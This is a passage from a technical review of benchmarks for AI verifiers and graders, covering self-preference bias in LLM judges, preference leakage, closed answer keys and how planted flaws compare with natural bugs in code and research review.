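The three parts add up to more than the total, so they probably overlap, but wrong answers clearly matter most. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test, and then gets credit for a wrong answer.

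In a planted-flaw benchmark, the inserter may wrongly judge that an edit did damage. A verifier that makes the same misjudgement earns a point for agreeing. About 14% of the items in Tampered ML are probably not valid. A verifier that guessed would choose the official answer in both orders on a quarter of these items, while one that shared all the inserter's misjudgements would do so on all of them. Sharing those misjudgements therefore adds at most 0.14 × 0.75, or about 10 percentage points, to the total score compared with guessing.

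Yuan and colleagues designed a remedy for each source. To broaden the topics, every model combines the topics that all the models proposed into one list. To vary the wording, a randomly chosen model paraphrases each question. To correct the key, the model that wrote the question rechecks its own answer against the other models' answers. Finally, the method pools the benchmarks from several models. It gives more weight to those whose scores agree with the pooled result, recalculates that result, and repeats until the weights settle.

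Pooling removed most of the bias. In the main mathematics experiment, the three item-level remedies together reduced the bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Simple pooling then cut it to 0.022, and the weights reduced it further to 0.014. Averaged over all the experiments, the full method reduced the bias from 0.113 to 0.009 and raised the correlation with human-written benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833.

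Much of this gain comes from dilution. If three models each write a third of the items, each has an advantage on only a third of the test, so a bias of 0.100 should fall to about 0.033. Yuan and colleagues measured 0.031 with three models and no weights. The item-level remedies also left most of the wrong answers in the key, whose accuracy rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%. A pooled benchmark may still be unfair to a model that wrote none of the items, because that model has no such advantage.

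### Graders that favour their own answers

If a grader can't solve a problem and guesses between a right answer and a wrong one, it will choose the wrong one half the time, no matter who wrote it. When the wrong answer is its own and the right one is another model's, this looks like a strong bias toward its own answers.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, corrected for this by repeating the comparison with a stand-in. Whenever the grader's own answer was wrong or inferior, they replaced it with a wrong or inferior answer by another model to the same question. They then calculated

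excess = P(grader chooses its own bad answer) − P(grader chooses another model's bad answer).

The guessing grader has an excess of zero, because it chooses either bad answer half the time.

They applied this baseline to reproductions of four earlier studies. Only 51% of the results remained statistically significant, and the baseline accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured. When GPT-4 judged news summaries, for instance, it chose its own inferior summary about half the time but chose other models' inferior summaries more often.

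Some models had a real bias. On the MMLU exam, the bias grew steadily with size across five Qwen2.5 models. The excess was 3 percentage points for the smallest and 19 for the largest, which chose its own wrong answer 62% of the time. The tested models are old, and today's leading models could be more biased if the trend with size continues.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) had already found that much self-preference is legitimate, because strong models often prefer their own answers when those answers are better. Harmful self-preference was concentrated on questions the grader itself got wrong, and having the grader reason step by step before its verdict reduced it. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated this with their baseline, the results were inconsistent, and reasoning seemed to increase the bias of some Qwen models.

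The low excess is only partly reassuring for a benchmark builder. A grader that can't recognise a mistake gives undeserved credit to every model that makes it, and models with weaknesses similar to the grader's make it most often. The baseline rightly excludes this from self-preference, but it still distorts the scores. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that verifiers were biased toward accepting their own wrong solutions and those of other models in their family. Even across families, they accepted more wrong solutions from models whose solutions resembled their own. So a grader from another company can still be too lenient if it tends to solve problems in the same way as the model it grades.

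Studies disagree about whether it helps to hide who wrote an answer. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of story constraints that models had selected from a shared list, so the sets carried no writing style. Without labels, self-preference disappeared. With labels, the judges raised the scores of selections marked as their own and lowered those marked as another model's, regardless of which model had made them.

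In contrast, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank full written answers to medical questions. Every grader ranked its own answer higher than outside graders did, even when the names were hidden. Revealing the names reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding them offers little protection. Graders also favoured answers from their own model family about as much as they favoured their own.

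Style could explain both results on unlabelled work, because written answers keep their style when the names are removed, while a selection from a list has no style to recognise. This doesn't explain why labels increased the bias in one study and slightly reduced it in the other, but the studies used very different tasks.

Precise grading criteria seem to reduce self-preference bias somewhat. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested graders that checked medical answers against lists of criteria. The bias was comparatively low for criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. The grader in FLAWS has an even narrower task, since it only decides whether an excerpt matches a recorded passage. The bias is a bigger risk when a grader rates how convincing or useful a whole review is.

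### Models that learn the grader's taste

A grader can also favour another model that was trained on the grader's outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the students against each other.

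For two students *i* and *j*, let W(*i*, *i*) be the share of comparisons that student *i* wins under the judge that taught it, and W(*i*, *j*) the share it wins under the other student's teacher. With A as the average of the two, the leakage for student *i* is

(W(*i*, *i*) − A) / A,

and the leakage score is the average for both students. If each student wins 60% of the time under its own teacher and 40% under the other, the score is 20%.

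With students based on Mistral-7B, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was the same with a second, larger student model. The effect can be large, but every large score in the main experiment involves Gemini, and two judges with similar preferences may show no leakage at all. The score alone also can't show which judge is wrong, because it measures disagreement between judges, not distance from the truth.

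Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers.

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

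The training method also mattered. The score fell to 5.2% when the students learned from the teachers' choices between pairs of answers, and was slightly negative when they only had a few of the teachers' answers in their prompts.

When asked directly which answers came from their own students, the judges did no better than about chance. But a small classifier told the three students apart 82% of the time, so the teachers had left a recognisable trace. In a follow-up with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove stylistic features cut the score for the GPT and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, which again suggests that matching an answer to a recorded flaw is safer than rating the quality of a review.

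In *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, Laura Dietz argues that this kind of dependence can spread through a whole field. She discusses search systems, whose builders often use models to judge which documents are relevant. At first, researchers confirm that a model judge agrees with people about the existing systems. Builders then find that they can improve their systems by adding the same judge as a component, for instance to reorder search results. As more builders do this, systems increasingly rank higher for agreeing with the judge, and the original check against human opinion no longer applies.

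In an extreme example from Dietz, a benchmark defines the relevant documents as the top 20 results from BM25, a classic keyword-search method, so BM25 gets a perfect score. She accepts judges as components of a system, since people also prefer the resulting systems, but objects to using the same judge to measure the improvement. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) cites an earlier study by Charles Clarke and Dietz in which UMBRELA, a popular model judge, stopped being reliable under these conditions.

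*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one model for grading but warns that the bias may persist, because models share so much training data. Dietz goes further and argues that builders can copy any automatic safeguard, including a panel of judges from different model families, into the systems under test. New human judgements are the only exception, since developers can train a model to predict old ones. Dietz therefore recommends checking the judge against new human judgements in every round of testing.

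The same cycle could affect planted flaws. If a developer trains a verifier on items from a benchmark's pipeline, the verifier may learn patterns typical of the model that inserted the flaws, as happened with the small models that Xu and Gao trained on agent logs.

### Whether GPT 5 and Gemini do better on their own flaws

FLAWS allows a direct test of the item advantage in flaw detection, because the two models that inserted flaws also searched for each other's. Xi and colleagues published each model's results on its own flaws but left them out of their ranking. The table shows the share of flaws that each verifier found with its ten excerpts.

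| Verifier | Gemini's 448 flaws | GPT 5's 265 flaws | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% | 15.5% | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 39.3% | 28.3% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4 | 25.9% | 19.2% | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4% | 13.6% | 0.66 |
| GPT 5 | 44.0% | 30.9% | 0.56 |

Gemini's flaws were easier for everyone, so the raw percentages don't show who has an advantage. The last column uses log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which make it fairer to compare a change from 14% to 23% with a change from 31% to 44%.

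The three outside models gained an average of 0.49 when they moved from GPT 5's flaws to Gemini's. Gemini should gain more than that if it has an advantage on its own flaws. It gained 0.66, so its estimated item advantage is 0.17. GPT 5 should gain less than 0.49 if it has an advantage on its own flaws, because it would lose that advantage on Gemini's. It gained 0.56, so its estimated item advantage is −0.07.

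Both estimates are well within sampling error. If all the results are independent, the standard errors are about 0.24 for Gemini and 0.20 for GPT 5. The two models' average advantage is 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.21 to 0.31. At the upper end of that range, a verifier that would otherwise find 30% of the flaws would find 37% of its own. The data therefore rule out a very large advantage but not a moderate one.

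The ranking shows no sign of an advantage either. The five verifiers finish in the same order on both sets of flaws, with GPT 5 first and Gemini last. In the translation experiment, by contrast, each model ranked first on the benchmark it wrote.

The filter in FLAWS could have hidden any advantage that models had in finding flaws they inserted, because each model had already discarded the ones it found. These were about half of the flaws that reached that step.

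To see how much this could matter, suppose that the filter finds half of the flaws and that every verifier's true recall is also 50%. The formula for a difficulty filter then simplifies to

recall on kept flaws = 0.5 − φ / 2.

If errors correlate as they do in SynthAVE, an outside model (φ = 0.34) would score 33% and the inserter itself (φ = 0.53) about 24%. The inserter's penalty would be nearly 0.5 in log-odds, which is larger than any average advantage consistent with the FLAWS data. A real advantage of the same size would cancel the penalty, and neither would show in the scores. To detect such an advantage, someone would have to test the verifiers on the inserters' flaws before any filtering for difficulty.

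*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro find mistakes in models' solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Both were worst at finding wrong steps in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's poor result on its own work may be due to errors that are hard to find rather than a blind spot for its own errors. Gemini also accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85% of those in GPT-5's, which is slightly better evidence that it is lenient toward its own work.

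### Adding a reviewer from another company

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested a model on its own planted flaws without a difficulty filter. According to the experiment's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten programs, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean, and planted five errors in each. Opus 4.6 and three models from other companies then reviewed the texts in new sessions. The table covers the reviews in which the model received the text without the original request. Precision is the share of reported errors that match a planted one, and F1 combines recall and precision in one score.

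| Reviewer | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |

Opus 4.6 had no obvious advantage on the errors it had planted, and none of the other models' F1 scores differed significantly from its own. But because only one model planted errors, the experiment can't separate the advantage of having written them from reviewing ability. If Opus 4.6 is a weaker reviewer than GPT-5.4, it could have had a real advantage and still scored lower. It did best on the programs, with an F1 of 41% against 30% for GPT-5.4, and much worse on the tutorials, with 25% against 41%. An advantage from writing the errors should have helped on both, so this looks more like a difference in skills.

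The scoring may also have underrated Opus 4.6. An automatic rule matched each reported error to the answer key, partly by looking for shared keywords. The key was in Korean, but 20 of the 30 reviews in Opus 4.6's first run were in English. Song didn't check the matches by hand, and the Opus 4.6 results don't include the raw model output that others would need to check them.

The study also gives a rare measurement of error correlation on planted flaws. In the first run, Opus 4.6 found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. From these figures,

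φ = (35/150 − 56/150 × 64/150) / √(56/150 × 94/150 × 64/150 × 86/150) ≈ 0.31.

This is close to the average of 0.34 between different models in SynthAVE, even though looking for errors in a document is a much more open-ended task than checking product labels. Both models missed the same 65 errors, compared with about 54 expected if their successes had been unrelated.

Despite this overlap, adding a second model helped. One review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors, while two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 64. The difference was statistically significant, but Opus 4.6's results varied widely between runs and this pairing was among the best. The advantage may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its independence. On the 29 texts where all the reviews succeeded, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to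 chance.

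## Scoring a verifier against the planted flaw alone

The reviewers in Song's experiment had a precision of 27% to 34%, so about two-thirds of the errors they reported matched nothing in the answer key. Some of those reports may have been right. The answer key is closed, meaning that it lists the planted flaws and assumes that everything else is sound. Song's scoring therefore treats a report as a false positive even if it correctly identifies a defect that was in the text before the planting.

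That assumption is often false. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a GPT-5-based checker to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers and reported an average of 5.9 per paper at NeurIPS 2025. Human experts reviewed 316 of the mistakes it flagged and confirmed 263, or 83%. At that rate, the average paper contains about 4.9 real mistakes that the checker can find, though many are probably minor.

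If each paper has one planted flaw and *k* others, a perfect verifier that reports them all has a measured precision of 1 / (1 + *k*), which is 17% for *k* = 4.9. FLAWS avoids this penalty by giving credit if any of ten excerpts matches the planted error. This scoring doesn't penalize a verifier for correctly reporting a few other flaws, but it also doesn't penalize nine wrong reports.

### How a closed key can reverse a ranking

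Suppose that 100 papers contain one planted flaw each, plus 200 other flaws that nobody recorded.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 60 | 50 |
| Unrecorded flaws found | 10 | 130 |
| Wrong reports | 10 | 20 |
| Precision under the closed key | 75% | 25% |
| Precision counting all real flaws | 88% | 90% |
| Recall of the planted flaws | 60% | 50% |
| Recall of all 300 flaws | 23% | 60% |

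Verifier A leads on both measures when only the planted flaw counts, and B leads on both when all real flaws count. B is probably the better reviewer unless the unrecorded flaws are trivial. A might also lead on planted flaws because it resembles the model that inserted them, if both models focus on the same few kinds of mistake.

The choice of answer key may also affect how real tools rank. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) compared two rankings of 11 AI code reviewers. One used a key of 136 issues that experts had listed in 50 proposed code changes. The other counted a suggestion as correct if the developer acted on it. The two rankings agreed fairly well on precision, with a rank correlation of 0.69, but not at all on F1 (−0.05). The rankings were based on different code changes, so the choice of key may not be the only cause of the disagreement.

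The experts' key was also incomplete. Each time experts went over the same 50 changes, they found real issues that earlier passes had missed. Zhang and colleagues identified 41 concerns that were missing from the key although at least three families of tools had raised them. Many of the most common were genuine bugs, including an off-by-one error that ten tools reported. Zhang and colleagues warn that agreement between tools isn't proof, because tools with similar training can raise the same false alarm. (Two members of the team work for companies whose tools the benchmark ranks.)

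Some researchers respond by not reporting precision. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), a study of code review, omits it because a comment that matches nothing in the answer key may still be valid. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and measured only how many each system caught. The best system caught 71 and made 512 comments, while the worst caught 30 and made 125. Across the 11 systems, the correlation between comments made and errors caught was 0.82. The longer lists may contain more valid criticism or more noise, and recall alone can't distinguish the two.

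### PROBE

A key can be closed even when nobody planted the flaws. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses snapshots of 20 software projects from the start of 2025 and a key of 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. AI agents searched the snapshots for bugs. In the main comparison, the best run found 20.8% of the fixed bugs, and no run had a precision above 8.1%.

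Even an ideal agent would have low precision, because maintainers were still fixing old bugs when the 18 months ended. Paina and colleagues estimate a precision of only 26% to 47% for an agent that reported exactly the bugs maintainers would fix within five to ten years.

A panel of models judged 100 findings from each of nine agents to check how many were real bugs. The panel confirmed 96% of the findings that matched a fixed bug and 84% of those that didn't, or about 85% overall.

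This check reintroduces the circularity, since three of the four judges were also among the nine models whose findings they judged. Simple self-preference doesn't seem to explain the high figure, because the panel confirmed only 73% of the findings from Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was a judge, but 94% of those from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which wasn't. The judges also had instructions to demonstrate each bug with a working example, which makes it harder to approve an imaginary one, but a model still decided whether the behaviour was wrong.

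One of the researchers graded 180 of the findings without seeing the panel's verdicts.

| Researcher's verdict | Findings | Panel confirmed | Panel rejected | Panel undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real bug | 103 | 103 | 0 | 0 |
| Not a real bug | 34 | 9 | 19 | 6 |
| Unsure | 43 | 35 | 5 | 3 |

Paina and colleagues report 93% agreement between the panel and the researcher, excluding the 49 findings on which either was undecided. In all nine disagreements on the remaining findings, the panel confirmed the bug and the researcher rejected it. The panel confirmed 86% of the findings it decided, and the researcher confirmed 75% of those they decided. The researcher confirmed 57% of all 180 findings, a share that could reach 81% only if every finding they were unsure about were a real bug. The figure of 85% is therefore probably too high, but even 57% is seven times the best precision under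 the closed key.

A real bug may be unimportant. Paina and colleagues estimate that maintainers would leave more than two-thirds of the agents' valid findings unfixed for at least ten years.

The kinds of bug that agents found were similar from one agent to another, but quite different from the kinds that maintainers fixed. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' findings and 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Failures to handle a supported kind of input made up 7.7% and 18.0%. (Claude models devised these categories and sorted the bugs into them.)

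The agents also tended to find the same individual bugs. Another model had an 87% chance of finding a maintainer-fixed bug that GPT-5.6 Luna found in all nine of its runs, but a 5% chance of finding one that Luna never found. If the other models had found bugs at random within each category, these chances would have been between 12% and 17%.

Shared blind spots could produce this pattern, but so could differences in difficulty. The agents also worked differently from the maintainers, because the agents mainly read code, while people often discover bugs by using the software. Bugs that appear only in a particular environment or when someone looks at the output made up about 15% of the fixes and 5% of the agents' findings.

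### FinVerBench

*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) found that several models reached perfect recall by flagging everything. The benchmark uses the financial statements of 43 large US companies. A program, not a model, changes a single figure by a set percentage, and the verifier has to say whether the statements are consistent. In the main test, 14 models received 62 altered sets of statements and 43 unaltered ones, along with a checklist of accounting relationships. Nine models flagged at least 95% of the unaltered sets, and seven of those flagged everything.

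| Verifier | Recall | False alarm rate | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed accounting rules | 51.6% | 0% | 68.1% | 75.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% | 60.8% | 64.5% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% | 76.3% | 59.6% |
| Seven models that flag everything | 100% | 100% | 74.3% | 50% |

A verifier that flags every statement has a higher F1 than both Gemma and the fixed rules, although it gives no information about which statements are wrong and its balanced accuracy is at chance.

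Panda examined GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms and found that 39 pointed to real but harmless discrepancies. The benchmark shows only some of the lines in each company's accounts. Cisco's visible current assets add up to $18.2 billion, for example, but the stated total is $35.0 billion because it includes assets that aren't shown. GPT-4.1 treated the gap as an error.

The checklist may have encouraged this, since it lists simplified sums without saying that lines may be missing. Panda wrote a prompt that includes this warning but didn't test the models with it, so the false alarm rates apply only to the original prompt.

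The same gaps undermine the high recall. Recall here counts any flag as a hit, so a model that flags an altered statement because of a harmless gap gets credit even if it missed the altered figure.

Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score was also partly due to an artifact. Some edits produced figures such as $534.66 million in statements that otherwise used whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered figures, the model's recall fell to 79%, still with no false alarms.

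Because FinVerBench changes one isolated figure, it also leaves out misstatements that are harder to detect. Someone who inflates revenue may adjust the costs too, so that the profit margin looks plausible and the totals still add up. A verifier that only checks sums could do well on the benchmark and miss this kind of fraud. Panda acknowledges that the benchmark may therefore overestimate how well models would do in practice.

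### Judging two designs or one

A pairwise test avoids much of the closed-key problem. In Tampered ML, both designs come from the same experiment, so they share any weaknesses that nobody recorded. The original doesn't have to be flawless, as long as the edit made the other design worse. But the format can't measure false alarms, because the verifier has to choose one of the two designs and can't reject both.

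Models did worse when they scored each design alone, even when Ebadian and colleagues gave them a separate scoring guide for each item.

Even this single-design test is easier than real reviewing, because a model gets credit whenever it scores the original higher than the altered version. A model that gives the original 40 out of 100 and the altered version 35 is counted as correct, although both scores are "weak" on the prompt's scale. A reviewer who has to accept or reject a proposal needs a cutoff that works across different experiments.

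The difference can be large. Suppose that a flaw lowers a model's score by 3.5 points on average, that random variation in each score has a standard deviation of 5, and that sound designs differ from one another with a standard deviation of 10. If all these differences are normally distributed, the original outscores its altered version in

Φ(3.5 / (5√2)) ≈ 69%

of pairs, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is close to Opus 5's result of 68.8%. With a single cutoff for all designs, however, the best possible balanced accuracy is

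Φ(3.5 / (2√(5² + 10²))) ≈ 56%.

The spreads are assumptions, but the direction holds whenever sound designs vary in how highly the model rates them.

### What a fair score needs

A benchmark needs sound items to measure false alarms, and someone has to check that they are sound. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated an earlier study of how often models reject correct programs. When the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix, six models rejected 20.3% of the programs that the original study had labelled correct. With corrected labels and each repeated program counted once, the figure was 5.9%. Farrag investigated the models' objections and found real defects in 79 programs that had passed a first audit of the labels.

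The false alarm rate should appear beside recall, because F1 depends on the share of items that are flawed. In FinVerBench's full collection of 1,985 items, 97.8% contain an error, so a verifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of 99%.

A verifier should also get credit only if it gives the right reason. Ebadian and colleagues had Opus 4.7 check the reasoning behind 8,781 answers that were correct in one order but wrong in the other. In 85.5% of these, the verifier had identified the planted flaw exactly, and in nearly all the rest it had pointed to the right detail for a different reason. Few of the correct answers were therefore lucky guesses. Because Opus 4.7 belongs to the same family as the inserter, two models from other companies rechecked 160 of its verdicts. GPT-5.2 agreed on 149 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 136, and most of Gemini's disagreements were on the lenient side.

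When a verifier reviews a program, running its proposed fix can test its understanding without a model judge, but research papers usually have no such test. When the models in Farrag's study correctly rejected a program, their fixes passed its tests 93.1% of the time.

Finally, someone has to judge the findings that match nothing in the key. A random sample is enough to estimate precision, and 100 findings per verifier give a margin of error of at most about ten percentage points. Running code can help here too, but it often leaves the question open. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) followed up 20 objections to programs that had passed their hidden tests by running the programs on the inputs given in the objections. The program's output differed from the reference solution's in two cases and matched it in nine, and the other nine objections gave no usable input. Even when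 there is an output to compare, a program may meet its specification despite a mismatch, or match the reference solution on that input and still be flawed on others.

Judging unmatched findings corrects precision but not recall. A builder can add every confirmed finding to the key, but the key will still lack the flaws that all the verifiers missed. Measured recall will be too high, especially if the verifiers tend to miss the same flaws.

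## Whether planted flaws stand in for natural ones

A benchmark of planted flaws measures how well a verifier finds planted flaws, but people who use verifiers care about natural flaws, the errors that people and models make while trying to do the work correctly. A planted-flaw benchmark might predict a verifier's recall on natural flaws, or it might get the recall wrong and still rank verifiers correctly. A correct ranking is enough for choosing between two verifiers, but anyone deciding whether to rely on a verifier without human review needs to know its recall on natural flaws.

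Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, sort benchmarks for hallucination detection by how the errors came about. Their three categories also fit other kinds of error detection.

| Origin | How the errors arise | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | A model does its usual task, and the builder looks for errors afterwards | RAGTruth collects models' answers and labels the unsupported statements | The builder can't control how many errors of each kind there are |
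| Semi-natural | A model makes genuine errors under conditions that the builder chose to provoke them | PsiloQA withholds the text that a model needs to answer a question | Errors that those conditions provoke are too common |
| Synthetic | The builder writes the errors or edits sound text | HADES alters words in existing text | The errors reflect the procedure that made them |

Planted flaws are synthetic, so FLAWS and Tampered ML belong in the last row, while CR-Bench-v2 and PROBE use natural bugs. The synthetic category is broad, ranging from flaws made by a program that flips one operator to subtle flaws that a model designs into an experiment.

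A lower score on a natural benchmark than on a synthetic one doesn't show that natural errors are harder to find, because scores can differ just as much between two natural benchmarks. *Hard2Verify* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a specialised checking model, scored 78.3 out of 100 at locating the first mistake in solutions from an older benchmark, ProcessBench, but only 37.3 on the paper's own benchmark. In both benchmarks, models made the errors without being prompted to fail, but the newer one has harder problems and solutions from stronger models. A comparison of planted and natural flaws therefore needs to control for other differences between the benchmarks, such as these.

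### Real bugs and mechanical mutants in the same designs

Software testers were planting bugs in programs, and faced this question, long before language models. In mutation testing, a tool creates buggy versions of a program, called mutants, by making small mechanical changes such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just et al., 2014) compared mutants with 357 real faults from five open-source programs. Test suites that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even after the researchers controlled for how much of the code each suite ran. This supports using mutants to rank test suites, but it may not extend to verifiers, which usually read code rather than run it. Some bugs that show up immediately when code runs are hard to notice by reading.

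*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) makes the best-controlled comparison for AI verifiers. The benchmark covers register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes the circuits of a chip. The verifier can't run anything. It reads a specification and one module, a self-contained piece of circuit, and judges whether the module meets the specification.

For each of 42 designs, Mahmud had a correct version of the module, one with a real bug and one mutant. The real bugs come from failed attempts by Qwen2.5-Coder models to write the module. Each mutant is the correct version with one mechanical change, such as a swapped operator, a flipped comparison or a number off by one. Simulation confirmed that the correct version passes its tests and the other two fail.

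| | Real bugs | Mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, all 12 verifiers | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Misses without Llama 3.3 70B | 19 of 462 (4.1%) | 5 of 462 (1.1%) |
| Misses by the three most accurate verifiers | 4 of 126 (3.2%) | 0 of 126 (0%) |
| Correct modules rejected, all 12 verifiers | 22.0% | 20.6% |

The verifiers missed about three times as many real bugs as mutants (28 against 9), so their recall was 94.4% on real bugs and 98.2% on mutants. The difference doesn't depend on Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest verifier, which missed 9 of the 28 real bugs and 4 of the 9 mutants. Ten of the twelve models missed more real bugs than mutants, one missed the same number of each, and one missed a single mutant and no real bugs.

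Mahmud reports that the difference is highly significant, but this overstates the evidence, because all twelve models judged the same 42 bugs and models tend to miss the same ones. If their errors are as correlated as in Kohli's study (0.39), the 504 judgements carry about as much information as 95 independent ones (504 / (1 + 11 × 0.39)), and the difference would be only about 1.4 standard errors. The true correlation could be lower, since misses are rare here. The direction of the result is plausible, but the factor of three is uncertain.

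Mahmud suggests that mutants are easier to catch because they change one visible symbol, whereas a model's bug sits in code the model wrote to look right. The mutants the verifiers missed fit this explanation. On the full set of 50 mutants, 6 of the 10 misses came from swapping the two outcomes of a conditional expression, which leaves an ordinary-looking line of code.

If the explanation is right, the result may not apply to flaws that a model plants. FLAWS and Tampered ML instructed the inserting models to make the flaw blend in, whereas a program that swaps operators does not disguise its changes. A flaw written by a capable model could be as hard to find as a natural one, or harder. Having a model plant a flaw in each of the 42 correct modules would test this directly.

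The twelve verifiers ranked almost the same by accuracy with real bugs as with mutants, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. However, half the items in each set are the same correct modules, and most of the errors are on those. The verifiers missed too few bugs to be ranked by recall alone. Only Llama stands out, and it was the worst on both kinds of bug.

### Six wrong labels and half of the misses

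The full benchmark pairs a correct module with a faulty one for each design. Most of the faulty modules are Qwen's failures, and engineers wrote the rest by hand. The benchmark originally had 120 pairs, on which the verifiers missed 118 bugs. Mahmud then examined modules that had failed only a few of their tests and found six that were not faulty. Three had correct logic but contained an explicit time delay that made the output lag behind the test's clock. The other three differed from the reference only in how the simulator handles the first moment of a run.

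These six pairs, 5% of the total, accounted for 59 of the 118 misses. The verifiers called the modules correct in 59 of 72 judgements, and each of those 59 counted as an error under the answer key. Ten of the modules labelled faulty came from a fine-tuned version of the code-writing model, and the wrong labels made most verifiers appear to miss 30% to 50% of them. After Mahmud removed the three with time delays, nine of the twelve verifiers missed none of the other seven.

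Wrong labels could still affect the comparison with mutants. A single mislabelled pair among the 42 real bugs could account for up to 11 of the 28 misses. (It couldn't account for all 12 verifiers, because the only module on which all of them disagreed with the key is one labelled correct. They rejected it because it contradicts a table in the specification, so they were arguably right.)

On the 114 pairs that remained after the audit, the verifiers rejected correct modules 325 times and accepted faulty ones 59 times. In the false alarms, they misapplied rules of the language, invented requirements not in the specification, or objected to legal but unconventional code. False alarm rates ranged from 2% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 59% for GPT-4.1, which missed fewer than 2% of the bugs. When a verifier rejects this many correct modules, its recall can't show whether planted flaws are easier to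 find than natural ones.

Mahmud checked whether the verifiers had found the actual bug. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the explanations behind all 1,309 correct rejections, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled their disagreements. In 94% of cases, the explanation identified the real defect. The exception was Llama, which flagged 74% of the faulty modules but correctly explained only 41%. Each judge was more lenient towards explanations from its own model family, by up to nine points in Sonnet's case. A person checked the 50 explanations that the judges had marked as describing a defect that didn't exist, and agreed with the judges on 48. The audit didn't include the mutants, so verifiers may have rejected modules for the wrong reason more often with one kind of bug than with the other.

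### A larger gap with less control

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, report a much larger difference. Five models reviewed 100 code changes with mechanically planted bugs and 50 real changes from eight major open-source projects. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 of 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real changes. Kumar et al. conclude that synthetic tests may overstate ability by up to twelve times.

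The planted and real bugs differ in almost every respect. The planted ones come from 13 kinds of mutation in only eight code templates, and many are textbook mistakes, such as a missing check for empty values. The median planted change is 5 lines long, and the median real one is 117. Kumar and colleagues call length the dominant predictor of F1, but their data can't separate length from origin, because no planted change is longer than 40 lines and only two of the 50 real changes are shorter than 50 lines.

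The labels on the real changes are also poor. The researchers automatically marked every passage that a bug fix removed or changed as the location of a bug, although fixes often include unrelated tidying. The published counts imply roughly 240 labels on the 50 real changes, or nearly five per change. If each change concerns one bug, a perfect reviewer that reports it once would have 100% precision but 21% recall (50/240), giving an F1 of 0.34.

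The 50 samples are changes that fixed a bug, and the paper doesn't mention reversing them. If the models saw the fixes unreversed, the new code no longer contained the bug, so a good reviewer would have had little to report.

A second test in the same paper helps estimate how much the labels matter. On 50 other real changes, with 136 human-written comments describing their problems, Haiku 4.5 had an F1 of 0.364. If these changes are about as hard as the first 50, bad labels explain around 0.30 of the 0.78 gap. The remaining 0.48 reflects longer changes, less familiar bugs, correct reports that get no credit because they are missing from the answer key, and any effect of planting itself. This split is approximate because the two sets of real changes come from different projects and had different graders.

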